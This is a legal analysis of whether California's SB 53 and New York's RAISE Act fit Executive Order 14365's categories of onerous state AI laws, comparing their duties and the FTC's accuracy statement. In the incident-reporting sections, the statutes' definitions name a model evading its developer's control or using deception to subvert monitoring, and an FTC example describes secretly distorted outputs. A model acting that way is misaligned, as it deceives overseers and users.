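# Do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Fit the December 2025 Executive Order's Categories of Onerous State AI Laws?

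## What the executive order asks reviewers to decide

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to push back against state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a review of existing state AI laws (the Commerce evaluation) that identifies the "onerous" ones. At a minimum, the review must identify laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" (the truthful-outputs category) and laws that may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution (the compelled-disclosure category).

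California and New York have both passed laws that might qualify. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and later amended it. Both apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power, and place the heaviest duties on the largest of them. Broadly, these companies must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their models and report serious safety incidents to a state office. Whether those duties fit either category depends on what the two statutes require and how section 4 is interpreted.

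### Why Trump issued the order

Congress has never passed a general statute on AI, and states have been passing their own laws. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's article *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), 38 states adopted or enacted AI legislation in 2025. Some Republicans in Congress tried twice that year to block state AI regulation. They first put a ten-year ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. They then sought a similar moratorium in the annual defense bill, but Congress declined to add it.

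The executive order was the fallback for legislation. In November, when the White House was still circulating a draft, Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) said that an order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

Trump gives his reasons for the order in section 1 of the official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, for Tech Policy Press, that Trump said at the signing he wanted developers to have "a central source of approval". David Sacks,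 the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained there of more than 1,000 state bills. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains a similar complaint about "a patchwork of rules, disclosures, and reporting requirements".

### What an executive order can do to a state law

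An executive order is a written instruction from the President, mostly to people who work for the President. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service that advises Congress, an order's legal force must come from either Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the presidency, or a power that Congress has given the President. A later President can generally revoke the order.

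Federal law can displace state law under the doctrine of preemption, which rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. The clause makes "the Laws of the United States" supreme over conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when the structure and purpose of a federal law show that Congress meant to displace state law without saying so. Courts find implied preemption where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. They also find it where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In all of these cases, the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as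 the "ultimate touchstone". Federal agencies can also preempt state law by issuing regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

A President's policy preference is not on that list, and the Supreme Court has rejected a stronger claim than the one Trump could make. The International Court of Justice had ruled that 51 Mexican nationals convicted in American courts were entitled to a fresh review of their cases, regardless of state procedural rules. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum instructing state courts to comply. One of the prisoners, José Medellín, relied on both the ruling and the memorandum in Texas and lost. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither was directly enforceable federal law that could preempt the state's rules (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Bush's claim was stronger because he had an international judgment to enforce,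 whereas Trump conceded in section 1 that the national AI standard does not exist yet.

A more recent case, *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), supports the same conclusion. The majority wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the criminal enforcement "priorities or preferences of federal officers". Commentary on SCOTUSblog classes that passage as dicta, meaning that the Court did not need it to reach its result, so the passage should carry less weight than *Medellín*.

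Many readers nonetheless took the order for a ban on state AI laws. The day after the signing, Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) collected headlines to that effect from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian, and pointed out that Trump concedes in the order that the administration "must act with the Congress". Bullock's *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, states that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws". The law firms Ropes & Gray and Morrison Foerster both advise that companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down. In June 2026, six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more.

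The order required the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force (the Task Force) to challenge state AI laws in court, and it gave assignments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission. Several of these tasks depend on the Commerce evaluation. The FCC, for instance, must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days after Commerce publishes the evaluation.

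### The wording of section 4

The Secretary must identify onerous laws that conflict with the policy in section 2, as well as laws that should go to the Task Force. The order introduces the two categories with the words "at a minimum", so the Secretary must identify any law that falls in them and may add others that conflict with the policy. That policy is a single sentence committing to America's "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework".

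This matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Secretary could conclude, for example, that SB 53 changes no model outputs and violates no constitutional provision, and still list it because its reporting duties seem too heavy. The word "onerous" should limit that freedom somewhat. The November draft, transcribed in the LessWrong post *Rumored Trump EO*, left the word out of the equivalent duty and required only a conflict with the President's policy. Under the final text, a law that adds a little paperwork might conflict with a "minimally burdensome" framework without being onerous. But the order defines neither term and gives reviewers no measure of cost or burden.

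The truthful-outputs category depends on the verb "require". A law that encourages developers to change their models, or makes a change commercially sensible, does not require one. In section 1, Trump complains that a Colorado law "may even force" models to produce false results, but the truthful-outputs category does not include the word "may". A reviewer who wanted a broad reading would reply that a requirement can be indirect. If a company can comply only by changing what its model produces, the law requires that change even if the statute never mentions outputs. That seems right, but the reviewer would then have to show that there is no other way to comply.

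"Truthful" is harder to interpret. In ordinary English a truthful output is an accurate one, and on that reading a reviewer has to find a true statement that the law makes a model abandon. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) suggests that the administration instead means whatever the model produces from its training data before anyone adjusts it. Its example is a hiring model that changes its recommendation of the best candidate to comply with a state ban on algorithmic discrimination. On this reading the original recommendation counts as truthful, whether or not it was right. This baseline reading covers far more laws, but it also implies that a state law requiring a developer to correct a model's factual errors would force the model to alter truthful outputs. The accuracy reading fits the words better, though the order itself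 adopts neither. The same phrase reappears in section 7, which calls for a policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission.

The compelled-disclosure category covers laws that "may compel" disclosure in a manner that "would violate" the Constitution. On a strict reading, "may" covers laws whose demands are uncertain, such as a statute that lets an official decide which documents a company must hand over, but the reviewer must still conclude that the demand, if it came, would be unconstitutional. On a looser reading, "may" also qualifies "would violate", so any plausible constitutional doubt is enough. The strict reading seems to fit the text better, because the drafters could easily have written "may violate" and did not. Even under that reading, the Secretary can reach the conclusion without a court ruling, and section 9 of the order creates no right that a state could use to contest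 it.

On either reading, the category does not cover every law that requires an AI company to disclose something, even though the administration often lists disclosure among the burdens it wants to remove. Governments often compel disclosure, for example on food labels and in securities filings, and much of it is constitutional. A constitutional disclosure law falls outside the category, however burdensome it is. To list such a law, the Secretary would have to use the general test and find that the law is onerous and conflicts with section 2.

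"Disclose or report" covers both publication and confidential filing. A developer discloses information when it posts a safety document on its website and reports information when it notifies a state office about an incident. Duties that don't require sharing information with anyone, such as keeping internal records, seem to fall outside both verbs.

Under the phrase "any other provision of the Constitution", reviewers could consider objections beyond free speech, such as the rule that states may not unduly restrict interstate commerce, which courts derive from the Commerce Clause. But the phrase is in the part of the sentence about disclosure, so a statute fits this category only if the way it compels information is unconstitutional, not if some other part of it is. The truthful-outputs category has no constitutional element. A law that made models alter truthful outputs would belong there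 even if it were constitutional.

### Naming a law and referring it

The Secretary can name a state law as onerous, refer it to the Task Force, name it as a law that promotes innovation, or leave it out. The first two are separate steps, joined in section 4 by "as well as", though both can apply to the same law. Some summaries merge them. Morrison Foerster, for instance, describes Commerce as publishing a list of laws that conflict with federal policy and referring "such laws" to the Task Force.

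Naming a law as onerous is a policy judgment. The Secretary does not need a theory of why the law is invalid, and the main consequence is financial, because section 5 puts some of the state's federal broadband money at risk. A referral is a recommendation that government lawyers consider suing. They need a legal claim to do so, and even a costly and badly designed law may not give them one.

Section 3 suggests the Task Force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". Ropes & Gray note that the Attorney General's judgment is not in itself a basis for preemption, so the Task Force would still have to persuade a court with a federal statute, a valid regulation or the Constitution. A referral from Commerce does not bind the Task Force, which is to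 challenge the identified laws only "if appropriate" and can also sue over laws that Commerce never mentions. The Task Force has existed since 9 January 2026. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline under the order.

The Secretary must "identify" laws in the two categories, but it is unclear from section 4 whether this means identifying them as onerous, as candidates for referral, or as both. Both seems the natural reading for the compelled-disclosure category, because any law in it is by definition open to constitutional challenge. The case for referral is less obvious for the truthful-outputs category, since a law can fit that description without breaking any rule.

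The final order adds a sentence under which the evaluation "may additionally" identify state laws that promote AI innovation. This addition probably explains a change to the broadband penalty. In *Rumored Trump EO*, the penalty applies to states with any AI law identified under section 4, while the final version has "onerous AI laws". Without the word "onerous", a state could have lost money over a law identified as promoting innovation.

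Omission from the evaluation is the weakest of the four results. Leaving out SB 53 or the RAISE Act would not mean that reviewers had found the law valid, and neither state could use the omission to bind the federal government later.

### Colorado, California and the exemptions

The order mentions only one state law, which the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205. That law addresses algorithmic discrimination and has little in common with the two frontier AI laws.

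The November draft of the order, which Transformer published in *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*, dismissed SB 53 as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The White House cut the passage before the signing. Bullock thought the cut lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable", and expected the same of the RAISE Act. But the sentence that creates the two categories is the same in the draft and the final order, and the draft attacked SB 53 for its disclosure duties. That is decent evidence that the drafters had SB 53 in mind when they wrote the compelled-disclosure category. The category also requires that a law violate the Constitution, and none of this is evidence that SB 53 does.

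The order's omission of New York is less significant because the RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* includes both the RAISE Act and SB 53 among the laws that Commerce could cover.

Section 8 protects state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, the state's own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined", but only from the bill that White House advisers must draft for Congress. These exemptions do not restrict the Commerce evaluation or the Task Force, though commentators have sometimes read them too broadly. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would leave child safety laws alone, and officials may well keep to that. But Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration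 Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, found no explicit promise in the text that federal agencies would spare laws on such subjects. So even if the White House decided that frontier safety was one of the "other topics", the Secretary could still name SB 53 or the RAISE Act as onerous.

### The questions in order

A reviewer who takes section 4 at its word would work through each statute as follows:

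1. What does each duty in the current text of the law require, and of whom?
2. Does any duty require a developer to change what a model produces, and were the outputs truthful before the change? If so, the Secretary must identify the law.
3. Does any duty compel a developer or deployer to disclose or report information? If so, would the compulsion violate the First Amendment or another provision of the Constitution? The Secretary must identify the law only if the answer to both is yes.
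4. If the law is in neither category, is it nevertheless onerous and in conflict with the policy in section 2?
5. Is there a legal claim against the law strong enough to justify a referral to the Task Force?
6. Does the law promote AI innovation, so that the Secretary may name it for that instead?

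## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, duty by duty

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are nearly the same law. In March 2026 New York replaced the text that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed three months earlier with one that follows California's, often word for word, so a reviewer can examine most duties once for both states. The main differences are that SB 53 protects whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act requires developers to file information about their owners, sets a shorter deadline for incident reports, and imposes higher penalties for repeat violations. Both statutes also have severability clauses that keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, so a verdict on one duty does not settle the others.

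### Coverage, dates and penalties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

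The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same definitions. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which probably excludes very few commercial models. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. Both statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

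- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Risks from information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere do not count, unless the other source is an AI model of this general kind.

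SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 developers have almost a year's experience of California's duties and none of New York's. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the New York office responsible for the law, part of the Department of Financial Services, had made its first full-time hire. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

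In California, only the state Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York law does not give private parties a right to sue.

In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reviewer who wants to call either law a burden on start-ups would have to explain why these duties are a burden without the penalties.

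### The safety framework

Large frontier developers must write a safety framework, publish it on their website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and how it manages risk from models it uses internally. New York requires the company to describe all this "in detail", a phrase that California's version of the duty lacks.

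Neither statute sets an acceptable level of risk or requires a particular safeguard. For instance, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but does not have to hire an assessor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, also treats outside audits as optional under both laws.

The state chooses the topics, and the developer writes the published content, which mixes fact, prediction and opinion. The description of its current security practices is factual. A threshold for dangerous capabilities depends on a prediction about what a model could help someone do, and whether the safeguards are adequate is a matter of opinion.

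The duty to comply with the framework makes the company's own commitments legally binding. If a developer promises not to release any model that passes a certain risk threshold and then releases one, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, even though neither statute contains such a threshold. The developer can change its promise, but must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must also review the framework at least once a year. The duty to comply governs conduct rather than disclosure, and a framework could include commitments about how a model responds to users, so this duty matters more for the truthful-outputs category than the disclosure duties do.

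Developers may redact published documents only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Reports on new models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

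Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. These additions are harder to classify. A company's statement that it ran a certain test is factual, but its conclusion that the model poses little catastrophic risk is a prediction that reasonable experts could dispute.

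A developer can put all of this in a system card or model card, which AI companies commonly use to describe a new model and its safety tests. Both states' legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The extra writing may be modest for those companies, but the laws turn a practice they could drop into a duty with a $1 million penalty.

### Confidential reports to the state

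Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. They are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas in New York this requires the office's agreement.

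All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. Both statutes cover four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

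This list is narrow. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger a report if nobody was hurt. Only the deception category covers events that have not yet caused serious harm, and it requires a difficult judgment about whether the behavior increased catastrophic risk.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in both states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. On the reporting forms, developers must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Most of this is factual, but explaining why the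 event qualifies requires the company to draw a conclusion.

The redaction rules apply to documents that developers publish, and neither statute gives developers a right to redact these confidential filings. Both statutes instead exempt the filings from public records requests. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries appears to cite the wrong section, though its intended meaning seems clear. It refers to summaries under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422.

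California officials may share confidential incident reports with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. New York's office may share confidential incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, and may consider those risks "at its discretion". Both states will also publish yearly reports with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

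Either state's office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### False statements, whistleblowers and ownership

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. The rule applies wherever the company makes the statement, including in an interview or an advertisement, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It restricts what a company may say but does not require it to say anything.

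SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It may not retaliate against them for doing so, and it must notify them of their rights. A large frontier developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who successfully sues can recover attorney's fees. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent whistleblower provisions.

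New York instead requires large frontier developers to register. Under section 1428 of the text on the New York State Senate website, none of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement must include:

- the company's names and addresses
- three points of contact
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns at least 5 percent, and everyone who did in the previous five years
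- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns at least 50 percent of the developer

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other material information changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list must leave out the contact details, but the statute doesn't make clear whether it will include the owners' names. Failing to file, or failing to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the portal opened in November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

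### The inventory

In the table below, "large" means large frontier developers and "all" means all frontier developers. Each duty applies in both states unless the table limits it to one.

| Duty | Who owes it | Audience | Fact, prediction or opinion | Who writes the words | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, and justify material changes within 30 days | Large | Public | All three | Developer, on ten required topics | Trade secrets and material sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons, with an explanation |
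| Follow the framework | Large | None | None: the duty concerns conduct | Developer writes its own commitments | Not applicable |
| Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | All, but only large developers add risk summaries | Public | Basic items are mostly fact, and risk summaries contain all three | Developer, on required topics | Same as for the framework |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | Large | State office | All three | Developer | No redaction right, but exempt from public records requests |
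| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | All | State office, or an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger | Mostly fact, plus a judgment that the event qualifies | Developer, answering set questions | No redaction right, but reports to the state office are exempt from public records requests |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements | All, with an extra rule on framework compliance for large developers | Anyone the company addresses | Compels no content | Developer | Not applicable |
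| Protect whistleblowers and notify them of their rights (California only) | All, but only large developers need an anonymous channel | Employees | The notice is fact | Developer writes the notice, and employees write their own reports | No redaction right for the notice |
| Register and disclose ownership every two years (New York only) | Large | State office, which publishes a list of filers | Fact | Developer, on the state's form | No redaction right, but the office keeps contact details off its list |

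New York's list of duties could grow, because section 1429 of the RAISE Act lets the office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or sending safety frameworks to the office. A reviewer should check the office's regulations as well as the statute. Spangler reported that Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", but the amended act contains no such duty.

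### How New York's bill changed

The RAISE Act went through four versions, and a reviewer can easily read the wrong one. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time the legislature reprints it with changes, so Senate bill 6953 became 6953-A and then 6953-B.

The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, protected employees who reported dangers, and set penalties as a percentage of a company's spending on computing power to train its frontier models. The A version, also on the Senate's website, kept the audits and employee protections but replaced the percentages with fixed maximums.

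The legislature passed the B version on 12 June 2025, as BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) records. This version, still titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has no audit requirement and no section on employees. It forbids a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm essentially means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or autonomous criminal conduct by a model. This version also requires developers to implement appropriate safeguards against that risk and to give state officials access on request to a nearly unredacted copy of their safety protocol. Hochul signed it on 19 December, as the bill's sponsor confirmed in a New York State Senate press release that day.

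Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that Hochul has used this "chapter amendment" process to sign bills she might otherwise veto. In her memorandum on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill appeared in the Senate on 8 January 2026. It passed the Assembly on 11 March and became law on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

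The RAISE Act no longer includes the bar on deployment, the general duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the officials' right to see the nearly unredacted protocol, or the Attorney General's express power to seek an injunction. A large developer now needs a current disclosure statement before it deploys a frontier model in New York, but the state does not judge whether the model is safe enough. The closest remaining provision to a risk-based bar is the duty to follow the framework, which stops a release only if the company has promised not to proceed.

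| Version | Annual independent audit | Bar on deployment at unreasonable risk | Whistleblower section | Maximum penalty (first violation, later violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5%, 15% of the cost of computing power for training |
| A version, spring 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | $10 million, $30 million |
| B version, passed June 2025 and signed December 2025 | No | Yes | No | $10 million, $30 million |
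| Amended act, signed March 2026 | No | No | No | $1 million, $3 million |

The amendments also changed who counts as a large developer. The B version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the test is now based on revenue, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties. The amendments also shortened the list of reportable incidents. Under the B version, a theft of model weights was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

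Some of the changes went against developers. The B version prohibited only false statements that a developer knowingly made in or about the documents the act required. The current rule covers any false statement about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The ownership filing is also new. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions from their own bill, including the 72-hour deadline.

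### The "mandatory annual audits" in a letter to Commerce

On 19 February 2026, members of Congress Gabe Evans (2026) and Nick Langworthy wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to include the RAISE Act, among other laws, in the Commerce evaluation. They described the act as imposing "mandatory annual audits, incident reporting, and broad liability provisions".

The letter's claim about incident reporting is right, but its claim about audits was wrong when it was written. Hochul had signed the B version two months earlier, and neither that version nor the amending bill then before the legislature required an audit. The most charitable reading is that the letter refers to the annual review in both texts, but in that review a company rereads its own safety document, which few people would call an audit.

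The letter's footnotes suggest that it relied on an earlier version of the bill. The sentence about audits cites a May 2025 press release on the state budget, issued a month before the RAISE Act passed. A later footnote, on the law's geographical reach, links to the A version of the Assembly bill. The Senate's A version requires an annual independent audit. It also contains liability rules that would void certain contract terms and let courts look past a company's corporate structure, which may be the "broad liability provisions" the letter refers to. The B version dropped both the audit requirement and these liability rules.

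The mistake is easy to make. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* also listed third-party audits among the newly passed bill's requirements. SB 53 could cause the same confusion because, according to CSIS, California's legislature added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, that does require third-party evaluation and takes effect in 2027.

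Which version of the RAISE Act a reviewer reads matters when applying section 4 of the order. The A version would have required a developer to give an outside auditor access to unredacted material and then publish the auditor's report, including any findings that the company had broken the law. The inventory would then include a duty to publish someone else's opinion of the developer, which would raise a different First Amendment question from any duty in the current act. A reviewer who relied on the B version would mistakenly test a bar on deployment that no longer exists.

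Readers can recognize an outdated text of the RAISE Act by the terms "safety and security protocol" and "critical harm". The current text uses "frontier AI framework" and "catastrophic risk" instead.

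## Does either law make models alter truthful outputs?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act probably don't make models alter truthful outputs, because neither contains a rule about how a model may answer its users. The only duty that could plausibly fit the truthful-outputs category is the duty to follow a published safety framework, since a company may have promised in its framework to block certain answers. But the company chooses what to promise, and a model that openly declines to answer has not given a false answer.

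That conclusion depends on what the category means, and Trump does not define it in the order. The best guides are the Colorado law he criticizes in section 1 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer protection agency, proposed in July 2026.

### The Colorado law behind the category

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Differential treatment means handling two people differently because of the characteristic. Differential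 impact is broader, so a hiring rule that never mentions sex can have a differential impact if it screens out far more women than men.

Trump's complaint makes most sense if it is about impact. Suppose a lender's model accurately predicts how likely each applicant is to repay, and applicants from one group have lower scores on average. The lender will turn down a larger share of that group. If the developer has to close the gap, it may have to move some scores away from what the data support. This is probably what Trump meant when he wrote that the Colorado law "may even force AI models to produce false results".

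The FTC has a similar concern. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency notes that the original law covered disparate impacts from a customer's foreseeable use of an output. A developer therefore had a reason to adjust its model before any lender or employer used it.

But the statute required less than the complaint implies. It required reasonable care, not equal outcomes, and the definition covered only unlawful discrimination. A developer that tested its system and documented the known risks might have complied without changing any outputs.

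Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that by 13 July 2026 Colorado, which xAI has also sued over its AI legislation, had repealed the rules at the center of the federal complaint. In a joint comment to the FTC, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026) explain that the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions in fields such as education, employment, housing, lending and health care from 1 January 2027. Developers must supply documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the new act divides the fault between developer and deployer. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

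The three groups think it is inaccurate to say this law makes companies suppress accuracy. The FTC thinks the new act raises much the same problem as the old one, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. That liability may well give a developer a reason to adjust its outputs, but it doesn't require the developer to do so.

### From marketing claims to preemption: the FTC's argument

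Section 7 of the order told the FTC's chairman to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. In response, the FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. In the accompanying announcement, the FTC (2026) reported a 2–0 vote and said Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

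The statement interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, which it also applies to AI, a company deceives customers if a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and it cites marketing material from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC also cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90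 percent of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than the FTC needs. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the figure may show that people rely on AI systems, but not what they believe about how companies train them. He adds that people might equally expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

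A company is likely to be deceiving consumers if it deliberately steers outputs toward an objective that users neither asked for nor would expect, and does not tell them. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, identifies the working test as whether the company designed its system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". The FTC gives the example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". Steering outputs this way to comply with a state law is as deceptive as doing it for profit, because the company's motive is irrelevant.

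A company can avoid the problem by clearly telling people that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests, because this changes what they can reasonably expect. The FTC wants these notices to be prominent and persistent, and more so the further the system departs from ordinary expectations. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter find it unclear whether it would be enough for a company to announce that it designs its outputs to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

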